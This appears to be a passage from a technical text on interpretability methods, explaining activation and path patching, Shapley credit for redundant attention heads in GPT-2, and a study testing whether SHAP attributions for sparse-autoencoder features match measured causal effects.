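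A standard test uses the sentence "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", which the model should complete with "Mary". We pair this clean prompt with a corrupted one in which, for example, three different names appear, so that no name is repeated. To measure the effect of one attention head:

1. We run the model on both prompts and save the head's activations.
2. We run the model on one prompt again, but overwrite the head's activation with the one from the other prompt.
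3. We record the change in the logit difference. A logit is the score from which the model computes a word's probability, and the difference here is the score of "Mary" minus that of "John".

We can copy activations in either direction. Denoising puts the clean activation into the corrupted run to test whether it is enough to restore the right answer. Noising puts the corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether the clean activation is necessary for the right answer. The two effects can differ in size. In the function with the product X1·X2, let X1 = 0 be the corrupted input and X1 = 1 the clean one, with N2 = 2 as before. The corrupted output is 4 and the clean output is 10. Denoising X2 raises f from 4 to 6, an effect of 2, while noising X2 lowers f from 10 to 7, an effect of 3.

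The difference of 1 is the interaction that Pearl's definitions leave out. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that, in general, denoising measures the natural indirect effect as Pearl defined it, and noising measures the same effect plus the interaction. (They use "natural indirect effect" for the noising result.) The interaction is small when the two prompts produce similar activations, and it vanishes when the later layers act linearly on the change.

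Vaidvanathan and colleagues then ranked attention heads by both measures. When the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the rank correlation was 0.996. On the John and Mary task, with all names changed in the corrupted prompt, the correlation was 0.509 in the smallest GPT-2 and 0.15 in the next larger version. Noising is the usual method, so most published rankings of this kind include the interaction.

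Activation patching lets a changed head influence everything after it. Path patching follows the influence of one head on another. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), the study that introduced the test with John and Mary, describes the procedure:

1. We run the clean prompt with the first head's activation taken from the corrupted prompt, and keep all the other heads at their clean values.
2. We record the activation that the second head would have had in this run.
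3. We run the clean prompt once more, change only the second head to the recorded activation, let everything after it respond, and measure the logit difference.

The result is a path-specific effect that excludes every route from the first head to the second that goes through another head. It includes routes through other kinds of layer, because the first run recomputes those layers. The "path" is therefore usually several routes, and anyone who reports its effect has to say which components they kept fixed.

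Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the value of path patching with a case in which head A affects the output and head B takes A's activation as input. A may act only through B, or it may act directly while B strengthens or weakens its signal. Patching the direct path from A to the output distinguishes these cases, which patching A as a whole cannot do. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) turns path patching into a formal way to state and test claims about which parts of a network produce a behaviour.

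Testing every head or path separately is slow in a large model. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a common compromise, in which researchers estimate the effects with a fast approximation called attribution patching and then check the most promising candidates by exact patching.

### Two units that can do the same job

Suppose that a network has two units, A and B, and gives an output of 1 if at least one of them is active and 0 otherwise. Both are active. Removing A alone changes nothing, because B is enough, and the same is true of removing B. If we start with both removed, restoring either one raises the output from 0 to 1. For the Shapley value, the first unit to arrive adds 1 and the second adds nothing, so each gets ½. The table compares this with a network that needs both units:

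| | Either unit suffices | Both units needed |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing A alone, B alone | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Effect of restoring A alone, B alone | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Shapley shares of A and B | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |

An engineer who wants to delete one unit without harming the network needs the first row. An effect of 0 for each unit does not mean that both can be deleted. A researcher who wants to find every unit that can produce the output by itself needs the second row. The Shapley shares divide the output of 1 between the units and are the same for both networks. They show that A and B matter equally, but not whether the units can replace each other or are both needed. Heimersheim and Nanda use the same two networks to argue that noising and denoising provide different evidence, since each method finds both units in only one of the networks.

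Mueller distinguishes simultaneous causes, as in the example, from backups that contribute only when the main unit fails. When he wrote in 2024, researchers had found backup heads in language models but had not yet shown fully redundant simultaneous causes. When several units in a real network share a role, each usually adds something to the output, so removing one still has a visible effect.

Backups also tend to compensate only in part. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backups made up about 70% of the loss. Suppose a main unit supplies 1, and a backup supplies 0.7 only when the main unit is missing. Removing the main unit then lowers the output by 0.3, and removing the backup changes nothing. The Shapley shares are ½·1 + ½·0.3 = 0.65 for the main unit and ½·0.7 + ½·0 = 0.35 for the backup. The backup gets this credit for what it would do if the main unit were missing, although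 it did nothing in the run being explained. Someone who wants to disable the behaviour has to know about the backup, but it isn't needed to explain how the network produced this output.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured such patterns in GPT-2 on 1,000 pairs of prompts. One head, which copies the correct name to the output, raises the logit difference by 2.575 when restored alone, more than any of the other 143 heads. Removing it from the intact model lowers the difference by only 0.294, which ranks it twelfth by removal. Restoration also underrates some heads. Nine heads that help the model detect and use the repeated name have almost no effect when restored alone, because the corrupted prompt has no repeated name. All nine rank in the top 26 by removal, but only one does by restoration.

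Some of the heads labelled as backups do take over when the heads that copy the name are removed. The effect of removing one of these backups was 0.05 with the copying heads present and 0.31 without them. But three of the four backups that most resemble the copying heads had about the same effect either way, so a similar function is not enough to show that one head replaces another.

The effect of a group of heads can change sign depending on which other heads are intact. *Interpretability in the Wild* identified 26 heads as the circuit for this task. Removing these 26 lowers the logit difference by about 4.76, while removing all 144 heads lowers it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads add 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but without it they push the model towards the wrong name and subtract 1.08. If we treat the two groups as players, the Shapley share of the circuit is 3.50 and that of the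 other heads is ½·(1.44 − 1.08) = 0.18. This small share makes the other heads look nearly irrelevant because their two sizeable effects mostly cancel.

*Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) applies Shapley averaging to patching effects, dividing an attention head's importance among its three input channels. The query represents what the head looks for, the key determines which positions match, and the value carries the information the head copies. Each channel can carry activations from the clean or the corrupted prompt, which gives eight combinations. The Shapley formula then splits the effect of switching all three channels among them. Eight combinations are few enough to compute exactly, which avoids the computational burden that Dixit and colleagues faced.

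### SHAP for sparse-autoencoder features

SHAP is still mainly a method for inputs. *Mechanist* (2026), which covers methods for studying how networks work, describes SHAP as evidence about inputs that complements research on internal mechanisms. In October 2026, Xie and Al-Moubayed tested whether SHAP also works for the learned features of a sparse autoencoder (*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*).

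Xie and Al-Moubayed used the smallest GPT-2, an autoencoder with 32,768 features for layer 7, and sentences from film reviews. They trained two probes, which are classifiers that predict from the features whether a review is positive. One probe was linear, and the other was a small neural network that used 116 features, chosen partly because they are often active. They computed SHAP values for each probe's output and compared them with two methods based on gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in a feature, and with the probe's weights as a simple baseline.

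They then changed the features in GPT-2 itself. They increased a feature or set it to zero, converted the features back into ordinary activations and let the remaining layers run. The effect was the change in the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful". The table gives the rank correlations between the scores and the effects of increasing each of the 116 features at the last position in the text. "Size" ignores signs, and "direction" includes them:

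| Probe and method | Size | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: SHAP and both gradient methods | 0.256* | −0.054 |
| Linear: weights | 0.096 | 0.410* |
| Network: SHAP | 0.279* | −0.157 |
| Network: integrated gradients | 0.278* | −0.046 |
| Network: gradient × input | 0.197 | −0.031 |
| Network: weights | −0.011 | – |

Some correlations look significant by chance when researchers run many tests, so the asterisks mark only those that remained significant after a correction for this. Xie and Al-Moubayed count six among 15 tests. However, SHAP and the gradient methods are mathematically identical for a linear probe, so there are only 11 distinct tests, of which four remained significant. When they repeated the experiment with ten random draws of 20 features, none of the 150 tests remained significant, but 20 features are too few to detect a moderate correlation reliably. The results therefore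 suggest that SHAP values are weakly related to the size of effects and unrelated to their direction. On the network probe, the three attribution methods agreed with one another much better than with the measured effects, with correlations from 0.42 to 0.80 between methods, so their agreement is poor evidence that any of them is right.

SHAP values for a single sentence predicted the direction of a feature's effect better than values averaged over many sentences. Among active features, the correlations for the linear probe were 0.144 and −0.311, respectively. Much of this advantage comes from the averaged values' negative correlation. The single-sentence values did not predict the size of the effect better.

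#### Inserted and deleted words

Xie and Al-Moubayed also made 100 pairs of sentences that differed in a known way, either by deleting the only word that expressed a sentiment or by adding a clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence. They checked whether SHAP gave higher scores to features whose activation had changed than to randomly chosen ones. They measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a changed feature ranks above a random one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

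The AUROC was 0.792 for insertions, but for deletions it was 0.520 with SHAP values for the single sentence and 0.509 with averaged values. GPT-2's logit difference moved in the expected direction in 77% of deletions and 70% of insertions, so the model did respond to the deleted words. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features, and conclude that attribution detects the presence of an influence more reliably than its absence.

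The experiment is better evidence for the gap between the two edits than for this explanation of it. The averaged SHAP values do not depend on the edited sentence, yet their AUROC also falls, from 0.792 to 0.509, so the two edits must change different features. One likely reason is that the inserted word always comes at the end, next to where Xie and Al-Moubayed read the features, while a deleted word can come from anywhere in the sentence. Deleting and inserting the same word at the same place would distinguish between the two explanations.

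#### What the test implies for causal Shapley values

Xie and Al-Moubayed used marginal Shapley values, which they call "interventional". Causal Shapley values would have been the same for these probes. The autoencoder computes all the features at one position from the same activations, so the features have common causes but do not affect one another. Heskes and colleagues proved that causal values equal marginal ones in this case. The weak correlations are therefore not evidence that a causal version would do better.

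The SHAP values explain a probe's predictions, but the effects were measured on GPT-2. A probe can use a feature that merely correlates with sentiment, even if GPT-2 doesn't use that feature to choose between "wonderful" and "awful". Advertising had the same role in the streaming company's model. We could compute do-Shapley values for GPT-2 itself by changing sets of features in the model and recording the logit difference. Xie and Al-Moubayed did not do this.

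Even those shares may not match the measured effects, because Xie and Al-Moubayed changed one feature at a time. If two features could replace each other, removing either one alone would have no effect, although each would get half the credit. A fair test of Shapley values would therefore also have to change features in groups. A test of causal values would be better with features from several layers, because earlier features could then act through later ones, which can make the causal and marginal shares differ.
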